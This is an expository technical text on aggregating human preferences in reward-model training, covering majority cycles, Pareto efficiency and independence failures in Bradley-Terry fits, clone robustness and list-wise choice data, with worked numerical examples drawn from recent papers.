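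A cycle in single labels can arise by chance, depending on who labeled what. Majority cycles among complete rankings can also arise by chance, with a probability that depends on the number of people and responses. That probability also depends on how "random" is defined, as three estimates for three alternatives show.

| Assumption | Chance of a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Three voters, each with a random ranking | 12 in 216, or 5.6 percent |
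| A very large odd number of voters, each with a random ranking | 8.8 percent |
| The shares of the six rankings are themselves random | about 6 percent |

The second figure goes back to Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1952 and can be derived from the correlation between a voter's opinions on different pairs. If each opinion is scored as 1 or −1, "a over b" and "b over c" have a correlation of −1/3 in a random ranking, because they have the same sign in two of the six possible rankings and opposite signs in the other four. With many voters, the majority margins for a over b, b over c and c over a approach a joint normal distribution with these correlations. The chance that all three margins have the same sign, which produces a majority cycle, is then 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or 0.088.

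The third figure comes from a simulation by Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. The simulation treats every division of the population among the six rankings as equally likely, including very lopsided ones. But large numbers of independent random voters divide almost evenly, so all the majorities are narrow.

Liu and colleagues' main theorem is that if at least three annotators rank n responses at random, the chance of a majority cycle somewhere among the responses is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. The chance therefore approaches one as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* mistakenly cites the theorem as if this happened as the number of annotators grows. With three responses and random rankings, the chance is at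 most 8.8 percent for any odd number of annotators.

When annotators rank many responses at random, a cycle is nearly certain. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples. With three annotators, each triple has a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of these triples has a cycle is therefore 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44 percent. For 300 responses, divided the same way, it is about 99.7 percent. The overall chance of a cycle is higher, because responses from different triples can also form one.

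Any cycle rules out a reward model that agrees with every majority, but one response may still beat all the others. The chance that such a response exists also falls as the number of responses, n, grows, though much more slowly than the chance of having no cycles. With three annotators, it falls roughly as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it.

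Liu and colleagues extend both results from uniformly random rankings to a more realistic model in which responses differ in quality. Each response has a weight, and annotators build their rankings from the top by repeatedly choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to the weights. The weights must stay between two fixed bounds however many responses there are. For any two responses, this model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so majorities in the whole population always favor the response with the higher weight and never form a cycle. The cycles come from asking only a few people about many responses of similar quality. If the number of responses stays fixed and their weights differ, adding annotators makes the cycles disappear. The theorem therefore shows that a small panel's majorities are very likely to be inconsistent over a long list of responses, not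 that a population's preferences are too inconsistent for a reward model.

Lirong Xia analyzed large electorates in general terms in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020). In Xia's model, an adversary assigns each voter a probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set, and each voter's ranking is then drawn at random from the assigned distribution. As the number of voters grows, the worst-case probability of a majority cycle either vanishes exponentially fast or does not vanish. It persists if, for instance, the adversary can make a third of the voters lean toward each of abc, bca and cab. It vanishes if every permitted distribution favors a over b, b over c and a over c by clear margins. In that case, pairwise majority voting satisfies all three axioms and almost always returns an ordering.

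Xia also shows that the conflict between anonymity, neutrality and always choosing a single winner becomes rare in large electorates. In the divisibility problem for strict orderings, for example, some profiles have a symmetry that prevents an anonymous and neutral rule from returning a strict ordering. With three voters strictly ranking three alternatives, these are exactly the 12 profiles with majority cycles, or 5.6 percent of all profiles. With nine voters, they are 94,080 of 10,077,696 profiles, or 0.9 percent.

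### Aggregating from a sample

A developer usually wants the result of aggregation to represent people who provided no labels. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models the data as a random sample of person-issue pairs, each with that person's ranking of the issue's possible outcomes. The mechanism receives only this sample and must return an ordering for every issue. It treats people as interchangeable, so it satisfies anonymity by construction.

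If each issue has two outcomes, majority voting works well. Qiu defines it as choosing, from a list of permitted combinations of answers, the one that agrees with the most sampled opinions. With enough samples, this combination agrees with the population almost as often as the best permitted one. To get within about ε of the best, the number of samples must grow roughly as d/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the list's Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of issues on which the list contains every possible combination of answers.

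Suppose the issues are the pairs of responses to one prompt, and the answers must form an ordering. Qiu's majority vote then returns the ordering that agrees with the most labels, which is Kemeny's rule applied to a sample. For m responses, d is m − 1. With three responses, the questions "a or b?" and "b or c?" can be answered in all four ways, but adding "a or c?" makes two of the eight combinations cyclic, so d is 2. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, but d is only 99. Kemeny's rule can therefore generalize from sparse labels, although finding its ordering for a hundred responses may take too long.

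With three or more outcomes per issue, the impossibility returns. Qiu restates the axioms for samples, so that each must hold with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as the sample grows. Pareto efficiency applies when the whole population agrees on the order of two outcomes. Independence requires the same order of two outcomes for any two populations that divide over them in the same proportions. A third axiom, convergence, requires the mechanism to settle on one order of two outcomes unless the population splits exactly evenly over them. Without this axiom, a mechanism given random samples might never settle on an order, however many samples it received. If every combination of orderings is permitted, no mechanism satisfies all three axioms. A larger sample removes uncertainty about what the population prefers but does not resolve this conflict.

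### Discrete rankings and continuous preferences

Discrete labels, by contrast, do remove one impossibility. Graciela Chichilnisky proved in 1980 that when preferences vary continuously, an impossibility arises even without independence. In the simplest version, each preference is a direction in a plane, such as the mix of more public transport and more parkland that a voter would most like to move toward. The rule must also return a direction, and it must be anonymous. If all voters choose the same direction, the rule must return that direction. It must also be continuous, so that small changes in the voters' directions never make the result jump. No rule satisfies all these conditions for two or more voters.

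The proof counts how many full turns the result makes as the voters' directions turn. If voter 1's direction makes one full turn while the others stay still, then by continuity the result ends where it began, after some whole number k of turns, which may be zero or negative. By anonymity, k is the same for every voter, so if all n voters make a full turn one after another, the result makes nk turns. We can gradually change this sequence into one in which all voters start from the same direction and turn together. The result's number of turns stays the same throughout, because a whole number cannot change gradually. But when all voters turn together, the result turns exactly once, by unanimity. So nk = 1, which is impossible if n is at least 2.

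The average direction jumps when two voters point in opposite directions. If one voter points to 0 degrees and the other to 179, the average is 89.5 degrees. If the second voter moves to 181 degrees, the average becomes 270.5, almost the opposite. At exactly 180 degrees, the two cancel out and there is no average direction. Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal showed in 1983 that, under some technical conditions, suitable rules exist exactly when the permitted preferences can be shrunk continuously to a single point. A full circle cannot be shrunk this way, but a half-circle or a disc can. The center of the disc represents complete indifference. A linear reward model that allows zero weight on every feature also allows complete indifference, so averaging the annotators' weights is continuous.

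With finitely many rankings there are no arbitrarily small changes, so every rule satisfies Chichilnisky's continuity condition. The Borda count, for example, is also anonymous and respects unanimity, so it meets all three of her conditions. Arrow's theorem still applies because it assumes independence rather than continuity.

Pairwise labels make the continuous problem discrete. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each voter as a direction in a model's feature space, but the training data contain only that voter's choices between pairs of responses. Three responses at the corners of a triangle divide the circle of directions into six arcs, one for each strict ranking. The labels stay the same while a voter's direction moves within an arc, and one label flips when the direction crosses into the next arc. The jump that Chichilnisky's theorem makes unavoidable can therefore happen in the labels,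 before any aggregation. Arrow's conflict remains, because the six arcs correspond to the six strict rankings of three alternatives, the smallest case of his theorem. Yuliy Baryshnikov showed in 1993 that the overlaps among the sets "a over b", "b over c" and so on around this circle also give a topological proof of Arrow's theorem.

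## Pareto efficiency in trained reward models

A reward model fitted with Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto efficiency if it can give every response any score. If it computes scores from a fixed set of features instead, it can rank response b above response a even when every voter prefers a.

### Free scores and the Borda count

Suppose annotators compare every pair among m responses equally often, and let p(a, x) be the share who prefer a to x. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyze the fit for this case, with enough labels that the shares are exact. They add a small penalty on squared scores, which guarantees that the loss has a minimum. At the minimum, every response a satisfies

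Σ p(a, x) = Σ 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(x)))) + k · r(a), summed over all other responses x

where k is a positive number that depends on the penalty and on m. If all voters have complete rankings, the left side is a's Borda count divided by the number of voters. The earlier equation for single labels is the special case in which every share is 0 or 1 and there is no penalty. The same reasoning shows that the scores order the responses exactly as the Borda count does.

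The result holds regardless of why the labels disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator applied. For example, Anthropic's public preference data mix comparisons by helpfulness with comparisons by harmlessness. In the idealized case, a model trained on such a mixture adds up Borda points from both criteria.

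Pareto efficiency follows directly, because the Borda count satisfies it.

This argument assumes equally many labels on every pair. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia drop that assumption in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* and define Pareto efficiency by counting labels. If a wins more of its comparisons with b than it loses, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other response, then a's score must be at least as high as b's. They prove that the fit meets this condition whenever the model's chance of preferring one response to another strictly increases with the difference between their scores. That includes the Bradley-Terry model and the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which assumes normally distributed errors. This holds because, if the fit gave b the higher score, exchanging the two scores would make the recorded labels more probable, so the original scores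 could not have been the best fit.

A simpler condition would require a to score at least as high as b if a has never lost to b. Noothigattu and colleagues reject it with an example in which a beats b 100 times, b beats c once, and c beats a once. The condition would force all three scores to be equal. The Bradley-Terry fit puts a 4.69 above b, with c halfway between them, which contradicts both of the single labels.

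Pairwise majority consistency fails even with free scores, as the earlier profile P shows.

### Scores computed from features

Real reward models do not choose each score separately. They turn a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding, and compute the score from that list. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features:

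r(x) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

This describes a network whose developer trains only the last layer, so training means choosing the weight vector θ. Each voter also has a weight vector and ranks responses by the corresponding sum.

A linear model can produce only some of the possible rankings. With two features, each pair of responses changes order when θ crosses a particular line through the origin, so m responses allow at most m(m − 1) strict rankings. The limit is 6 of 6 possible rankings for three responses, 12 of 24 for four, and 90 of about 3.6 million for ten. The model may therefore be unable to produce the Borda ranking.

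### One voter and a vector of fixed length

Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto efficiency can fail even with a single voter if the length of θ is limited. Let the voter's weights be (0.5, 1), and let the responses be a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter's scores are 0.5 for a, 0.05 for c and 0 for b, so the voter ranks them acb. If θ must have length 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at about θ = (0.998, 0.055). This θ scores c at −0.094 and b at 0, which reverses the voter's preference for c over b.

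The table compares this vector with the voter's own, rescaled to length 1. The lead is the preferred response's score minus the other's.

| Comparison | Distance between features | Lead, voter's vector | Loss | Lead, best fit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.00 | 0.447 | 0.494 | 0.998 | 0.314 |
| a over c | 1.10 | 0.402 | 0.512 | 1.093 | 0.289 |
| c over b | 0.14 | 0.045 | 0.671 | −0.094 | 0.741 |
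| Total | | | 1.677 | | 1.344 |

The voter's vector ranks all three pairs correctly, but by small margins. Turning θ toward (1, 0) more than doubles the margins in the two comparisons that involve a. It also reverses the order of b and c, but they are so close together that this error adds only 0.07 to the loss.

The problem disappears without a limit on length. Multiplying the voter's vector by a large number increases all three leads and brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, which no vector that reverses b and c can do. However, developers often penalize large weights, which works like a length limit. The penalty in the first subsection did not cause this problem for free scores.

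### Disagreement between voters

When voters disagree, the loss itself keeps θ short. If one voter prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, the loss contains both log(1 + exp(−s)) and log(1 + exp(s)), where s is a's lead over b. One of these terms grows large whenever s is far from zero. If voters prefer a to b by 2 to 1, the loss on that pair alone is lowest when s is log 2, or about 0.69, and a longer θ would overshoot that value. When the disputed comparisons point in enough different directions, they limit θ in every direction.

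With three responses that do not lie on a line, two weights can produce any score differences, so the fit is effectively unconstrained. A fourth response is enough to allow a Pareto violation. We can add d = (−1, −1) to the example and give two voters the weights (0.5, 1) and a third voter the weights (−1, 0). From best to worst, the first two rank the responses acbd and the third ranks them dcba. All three prefer c to b, and every other pair splits 2 to 1. With no limit on the length of θ, the Bradley-Terry loss over all 18 labels is lowest at about θ = (0.36, 0.29).

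| Response | Features | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Free scores | Linear scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | −1 | 1.10 | 0.36 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.10 | −0.007 |
| d | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.65 |

The free fit follows the Borda count, which gives a and c six points each and b and d three each, so it puts c well above b. The linear model has to give b and c similar scores because their features are similar, and it wrongly ranks b above c. If the voters were principles, with helpfulness counted twice and harmlessness once, c would be both more helpful and less harmful than b but would score lower. The linear fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two of the three voters rank the options acbd and a linear model can produce that ranking.

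The mistake makes little difference to the loss. The minimum total loss is 11.746, and vectors that rank c above b can bring it down to almost 11.747.

The gap between b and c is also tiny, at 0.007, but the model uses the same θ to score responses that nobody has labeled. The response (−1, 1) differs from b in the same direction as c does, but ten times as far. All three voters would clearly prefer it to b, but the model scores it 0.07 lower than b.

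Farkas' lemma gives a simple test for such errors. If there is at least one change to a response that every voter would welcome, then θ agrees with the voters on all such changes exactly when it is a sum of their weight vectors with nonnegative multipliers, not all zero. In the example, writing (0.36, 0.29) as a sum of the voters' weight vectors requires a multiplier of −0.22 for voter 3. The fitted vector therefore points further away from voter 3's than either of the other two voters' vectors does.

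### The theorem for convex losses

Ge and colleagues prove that changing the loss doesn't help, at least for the losses developers normally consider. Their loss ℓ is a function of the rejected response's score minus the preferred response's. If ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere, and is either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex, then fitting a linear reward with it violates both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency on some data set. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss, the exponential loss and the hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred response is ahead by a set margin. The condition on ℓ(0) excludes losses that are at their minimum when all scores are equal.

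The proof starts with three responses that one group of voters ranks abc and a smaller group ranks cba. These rankings determine the best θ. The proof then adds an identical copy of each response, which multiplies the loss by four and adds a constant, so the best θ stays the same. Finally, it moves the copy of c slightly in a direction that every voter likes but that lowers the score the model gives it. If the move is small enough, the best θ hardly changes, so the model ranks the copy below the original.

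The paper gives the larger group the weights (1, 1), but these would rank the copy of c below c. The proof still works with weights (1, K) if K is large enough.

The theorem proves that every such loss violates Pareto efficiency on at least one data set, but it does not show that violations are common. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not claim to outperform current training methods.

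### A linear program for one data set

For a particular data set, a developer can ask whether any linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences. This is a linear program with the weights as variables and one inequality for every pair in which all voters prefer a to b:

θ · (x_a − x_b) ≥ 1

The 1 on the right only excludes ties, because any θ that ranks these pairs correctly satisfies the inequalities once it is multiplied by a large enough number. The example with four responses has one inequality, −0.1θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ ≥ 1, and θ = (0, 10) satisfies it.

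If the voters are linear, the program always has a solution, because any voter's weights satisfy every preference that all voters share. So the violation in the example comes from the loss, and the model could have avoided it.

If voters are not linear, the program may have no solution. Suppose length is the only feature, and everyone prefers an answer of length 1 to answers of length 0 and length 2. The inequalities are then θ ≥ 1 and −θ ≥ 1. Adding them, each with a multiplier of 1, gives 0 ≥ 2, so no linear reward on this feature respects both preferences, whatever loss the developer uses. The program therefore distinguishes a fault in the loss from a fault in the features. The result depends on which pairs count as unanimous, which is uncertain when most pairs have only one label.

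A developer could add such inequalities to the training problem, with a tiny positive number in place of the 1. The size of that number matters here because the loss depends on the length of θ. If the loss is convex, the problem remains convex and so tractable. In the example with four responses, adding the inequalities would raise the loss by only about 0.001. But they constrain only the pairs included in them. The constrained fit is close to θ = (0.33, 0.33), which still scores an unlabeled response at (−0.1, 0.07) below b, although all three voters prefer it to b.

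### A rule based on feasibility checks

Ge and colleagues first try a smaller change to training, penalizing the model only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair. This restores pairwise majority consistency for any nondecreasing loss that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere. If a linear model can produce the majority ordering, scaling up its weights brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value, while any other ranking has a loss of at least ℓ(0).

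Pareto efficiency still fails for this method, and Ge and colleagues prove that it fails for every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. Their example has five voters, four features and nine responses. Eight responses have 1 or −1 in one feature and 0 in the others, and the ninth, c*, has 1/5 in every feature. A majority of the voters prefers c* to each of the others. But no linear reward puts c* first, because its score is at most 4/5 of the largest weight's absolute value, and one of the other responses scores that value. So any linear rule must rank some response above c*. For each of the eight other responses, there is a profile with the same majorities in which all five voters prefer c* to it. A rule that depends only on majorities returns the same result for all these profiles, so it violates Pareto efficiency on one of them.

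The earlier proposal to replace each pair's labels with one label for the majority's choice therefore loses its Pareto efficiency when scores are linear.

The linear version of Kemeny's rule can also reverse a unanimous preference, although Kemeny's original rule never does. The linear version returns the ranking with the fewest disagreements among those that a linear reward can produce, and it satisfies pairwise majority consistency. Its loss counts disagreements and isn't convex, so the theorem for convex losses does not cover it.

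Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which makes Pareto efficiency a constraint and fills the ranking from the top. A response's Copeland score is the number of others it beats by majority. Among the responses that some θ can put first while respecting every unanimous preference, the rule gives first place to the one with the highest Copeland score. It fills each later place in the same way, keeping the places above it fixed. Each check is a linear program like the one above, with further inequalities for the places already filled and for the response being checked. Ranking 100 responses takes at most 5,050 such programs. In the example with four responses, the Copeland scores are 3 for a, 2 for c, 1 for b and 0 for d. The first voter's weights produce that order, so the rule returns acbd.

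If the voters are linear, the rule satisfies Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first whenever a majority of voters do, and keeps the winner first if a voter moves it up. It violates separability, which requires that if the rule produces the same ranking for two separate groups of voters, it also produces that ranking for the combined group.

The rule requires data on which response the majority prefers in every pair and whether that preference is unanimous. Sparse labels do not provide all of this. Ge and colleagues suggest either estimating the missing information by sampling or fitting a weight vector to each voter's labels and deriving a full ranking from it. If real annotators' preferences are not exactly linear, it may be impossible to satisfy all the constraints at once.

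Many weight vectors produce the same ranking of the labeled responses, and the rule does not determine which one to use. These vectors can rank new responses differently. They can also set different gaps between scores, and the later training of the language model depends on those gaps.

Pareto efficiency is also likely to matter only when there are few voters. Hollender and Kraiczy note that agreement among all raters becomes less likely as their number grows, so they consider Pareto efficiency more relevant when the voters are a handful of written principles.

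### Polynomials and small networks

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible model can still produce these violations if its flexibility is fixed before the data are chosen, even though the free fit has none. Their first theorem concerns rewards that are polynomials in the features. For every degree d, there is a data set on which the best polynomial of degree at most d violates both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency. Two features and three linear voters are enough. The loss must be strictly convex, bounded below, differentiable and increasing at zero, as the Bradley-Terry loss is.

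In the proof, two voters want only more of the first feature, x, and one wants only more of the second, y. The proof places one response and its copy at the origin, and the others on d lines that do not pass through it. It chooses their positions so that the function −x − y gives every response the score it would get in a free fit if the copy and its original had to score equally. Along each line, every gain of 1 in x comes with a loss of 2 in y, so −x − y rises with x, as the majority wants, even though the function penalizes both features. Together with the one at the origin, the responses on the lines are numerous enough that no other polynomial of degree at most d gives these scores. The proof then moves the copy slightly up in both x and y. All three voters now prefer it to the original, but the model ranks it lower.

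The construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for linear rewards and 112 for polynomials of degree 10. It matters whether the degree or the responses are chosen first. For m responses with different features, a polynomial of degree m − 1 can produce any scores, so the fit is again unconstrained and respects every unanimous preference among them. A developer with a given data set can therefore always choose a high enough degree, but this does not guarantee that the fit respects unanimous preferences about responses outside the data.

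The second theorem concerns neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a line and increases steadily on the other, and the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the units' outputs. For every width of at least two units, there is a finite bound W such that training violates Pareto efficiency on some data set when all parameters must lie between −W and W. The theorem does not establish a violation for every W or cover networks with unbounded parameter values.

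The proof again works by preventing the model from deviating. The units' lines divide the plane into a limited number of regions, and the network is linear within each. With enough responses, some region must contain three that do not lie on a line, and their scores determine the linear function there. The proof needs 27 responses for two units and about 1.5 million for a hundred, with complete comparisons among them. Smaller data sets may also produce violations, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them in a wide network trained on ordinary data. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of a fixed architecture.

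### Choosing the comparisons

A developer can also keep the linear model and the loss but change the data. A linear voter's preference between two responses depends only on the direction from one to the other, but the loss also depends on the distance. In the example with one voter, a was far from both b and c, in almost the same direction, so the two comparisons with a outweighed the one between b and c, which were close together.

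Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards satisfy Pareto efficiency if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and all have the same length. At least two voters' weights must also point in different directions, and the loss must be convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. The guarantee extends to every pair of responses, including those that no annotator has seen. By symmetry, each voter's share of the loss depends only on the length of the learned weights θ and their angle to that voter's weights, and a smaller angle gives a lower loss. If θ reversed a unanimous preference, turning it toward the direction of that preference could reduce its angle to every voter's weights. This would lower the total loss, so θ could not have been the best fit.

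Both conditions on the data matter. Even with uniform directions, the Bradley-Terry fit can violate Pareto efficiency if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others. Hollender and Kraiczy show this with an example in which two voters have nearly equal weight and almost opposite preferences, and the lengths of the comparisons follow an ellipse.

A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference between two responses' features by its length before computing the loss. In the example with three voters, this alone changes the best fit from (0.36, 0.29) to about (0.07, 1.58), which puts c ahead of b by 0.15. It works less well in the example with one voter and a fixed length, where c ends up ahead by only 0.0002. Adding an exact copy of a to the data then reverses the order again, because the directions are still uneven. Evening them out may require reweighting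 the comparisons or collecting new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many a developer would need.

Pairwise majority consistency can fail even under these ideal conditions. With the Bradley-Terry loss, symmetry makes the best θ point in the direction of the average of the voters' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. If 51 percent of voters care only about the first feature and 49 percent only about the second, θ points along (0.51, 0.49). Majority consistency would require θ to point along (1, 0), and to jump to (0, 1) if 2 percent of the voters switched to the second feature. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable, since a compromise between the two groups may be better.

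The average also depends on the units in which the developer measures the features. If half the voters care about each feature, uniform comparisons lead to equal weights. Suppose the developer then halves the unit for the first feature, which doubles its values, and again makes the comparisons uniform. The fit gives equal weights to the new numbers, so the same difference in the first feature counts twice as much as before. Both results are Pareto efficient, but they rank some responses differently, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

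## Independence and majority cycles in trained reward models

A reward model with a free score for each response never reverses a unanimous preference, but it violates Arrow's independence, as the earlier profiles P and Q showed. Each fitted score depends on the response's wins against all its opponents, so a label comparing a and c can change whether a ranks above b. Adding a response to the data can also change that ranking, because it gives a and b another opponent.

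### Near-duplicate responses

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which adding an exact copy of one response changes which other response comes first. Forty percent of annotators rank three responses abc from best to worst, 30 percent rank them cab and 30 percent bca. Their choices are noisy, and each annotator prefers a response to the next one down at odds of 10 to 1. In the pooled labels, a beats b 64 percent of the time, b beats c 64 percent, and c beats a 55 percent. The table shows how often each response wins, averaged over its opponents.

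| Response | With a, b and c | With a second copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.545 | 0.514 |
| b | 0.500 | 0.546 |
| c | 0.455 | 0.470 |

The Bradley-Terry fit puts a ahead of b by 0.12 with three responses, but puts b ahead of a by 0.10 when the copy of c is added, although nobody's preferences have changed. The copy makes results against c count twice, and b does better against c than a does. This violates the deletion condition, because removing the copy reverses the order of a and b.

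Nicolaus Tideman proposed a requirement against such effects in 1987. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Removing one clone must not change whether the winner comes from that group or which outsider wins. Procaccia and colleagues adapt the idea to responses that are similar but not identical, such as two answers that differ in one adjective. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of labeled responses and any tolerance δ, there is some distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ, and the scores of those two responses differ by at most δ. The definition assumes that the recorded shares match the annotators' true shares before and after the addition. It limits changes to every existing score, whereas Tideman's requirement covers only the winner. But ε may depend on the set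 of responses, so the definition doesn't specify how close a paraphrase must be.

Their remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of the feature space that lies closer to it than to any other labeled response. The loss on each pair is multiplied by both responses' weights, and the penalty on each response's squared score is multiplied by that response's weight. For example, if the space is a unit square and the responses lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A new response at (0.9, 1) gets a weight of 0.395 and reduces the weight of its neighbor at (1, 1) to 0.025. Adding the second response therefore raises the cluster's total weight only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.42.

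Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's scores change at most in proportion to the distance between responses. When the scores are unconstrained, the weighted fit ranks responses by their weighted average win rate. It is therefore anonymous and Pareto efficient, since a response that everyone prefers to another does at least as well against every opponent. It still violates independence, because it matches the standard fit whenever the weights are equal. It also violates neutrality, because a response's influence depends on where it lies in the feature space, and a response far from all the others can get a large weight for that reason alone.

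Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted loss on one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Neural networks trained with the standard loss scored romance highest on the original data and art highest once the data included extra near-copies, or clones. With the weighted loss, the average score for each topic stayed roughly the same across the two datasets. The test shows that clones can change which topic scores highest in text with a realistic embedding, but they draw no conclusion about how common harmful clones are in practice.

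### Choosing from longer lists

Near-copies cause a different problem when annotators pick a favorite from three or more responses. The usual loss for such data assumes Luce's condition, under which the ratio between two responses' chances of being picked does not depend on the other responses offered. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show that this assumption can make training favor the less popular kind of response.

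Suppose 60 percent of annotators like one kind of response, 40 percent like another, and each picks at random among responses of the kind they like.

| Responses on the list | Share of choices | Fitted lead of the first kind |
|---|---|---|
| One of each kind | 60 and 40 percent | log(3/2), or 0.41 |
| Two of the first kind, one of the second | 30, 30 and 40 percent | log(3/4), or −0.29 |

The two popular responses split their supporters, and the model takes this as evidence that each is worse than the third.

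The same thing can happen when a language model generates the lists itself. Suppose it writes the first kind with probability q, and each list has k responses. The fit then favors the first kind only if the share of annotators who like it exceeds

F = (q − qᵏ) / (1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ)

F is the average share of first-kind responses on lists that contain both kinds. A reward model that scores both kinds equally predicts that people will choose the first kind that often. If they choose it less often, training lowers the first kind's score. For pairs, F is always 1/2, so the kind that most people prefer scores higher. If the language model writes the first kind 80 percent of the time, F rises to 0.60 with three responses per list, 0.66 with four and 0.78 with ten. On lists longer than two, the more often the language model writes the kind that most people prefer, the larger the majority that kind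 needs to score higher.

Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, instructed to look for an informative answer 70 percent of the time and a concise one 30 percent. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time, whatever the length of the list. The researchers trained a reward model based on Google's PaLM 2, using 800 lists, and tested it on 1,000 pairs. It picked the preferred answer about 70 percent of the time after training on pairs, but less than half the time after training on lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. This was as expected, because the three GPT-4 answers split 70 percent of the choices and so get about 23 percent each, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30 percent.

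Annotators can still see longer lists if they rank every response and the developer splits each ranking into pairs. In the first example, each popular response then beats the third by 60 to 40. Recording only the favorite, as a win over each of the others, does not help, because each popular response then has 30 wins against the third for every 40 losses.

Ordinary reward training on pairs avoids this failure, as does direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Some other methods fail even with pairs. One is inclusive learning, which is meant to reproduce the diversity of people's preferences and uses the language model's own log-probability of a response as its score. If 60 percent of people prefer the first of two kinds of response, each response of that kind should be 1.5 times as probable as each of the second.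 With ten possible responses of each kind, the model writes the first kind 60 percent of the time, as intended. With ten of the first kind and 100 of the second, it does so only 13 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favor ideas that take more words to express, because a long answer has more equivalent wordings than a short one.

### Features that hide or reveal a cycle

A reward model must give the same score to any responses with identical features, so the features determine which disagreements it can detect. Jing Dong, Yaoliang Yu and Pascal Poupart study the consequences in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. In their example, responses a, b and c have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). In the pooled labels, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each two-thirds of the time.

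A model that uses both features has the same problem as the fit to the three voters at the start. Around the cycle, the log-odds of the three pairs add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but the score differences add up to 0. The model therefore can't match all three log-odds, and the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

A model that uses only the first feature must give a and c the same score. Because b loses to a two-thirds of the time and beats c two-thirds of the time, its results against the two average out to an even split. Equal scores for all three fit that average exactly, so they don't reveal the cycle.

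Their decomposition separates these two kinds of error. For each pair of responses, let p be the pooled share that prefers the first. Let p̃ be the average share over all pairs that the features cannot distinguish from this one, and let q be the share the model predicts. Predicting q when the true share is p adds the following amount to the loss:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

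The model's excess loss is its loss minus that of a predictor that outputs p for every pair. It equals the average of D(p, p̃) plus the average of D(p̃, q). The first term is the embedding loss, which measures the information that the features discard. The second is the agreement cost, which measures how far the scores fail to fit the remaining preferences. The sum is exact because q is the same for all pairs that have the same features, so the model can fit only their average preference.

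| Excess loss per label in the example | First feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding loss | 0.057 | 0 |
| Agreement cost | 0 | 0.057 |
| Total | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Richer features reduce the embedding loss because p̃ averages over fewer pairs and comes closer to p. But they can increase the agreement cost because conflicts that used to cancel out no longer do.

In the table, the total stays the same. In general, it cannot rise if the richer features include the old ones and training finds the best scores, because the model could always reuse its old scores. The paper's conclusion that the richest features can be worse than intermediate ones therefore does not follow for a reward model fitted to its minimum on the full pooled preferences. Richer features may still do harm by overfitting a small number of labels, but the decomposition doesn't measure that.

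### What the lower bound assumes

The paper's main theorem puts a floor under the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²C, with ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ))

Here e is the average of (p − p̃)², and C is a weighted probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in p̃ with every majority at least 1/2 + δ. Each cycle's weight is the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among its three pairs. The paper says this gives less weight to nearly even splits, but p̃(1 − p̃) is largest for them.

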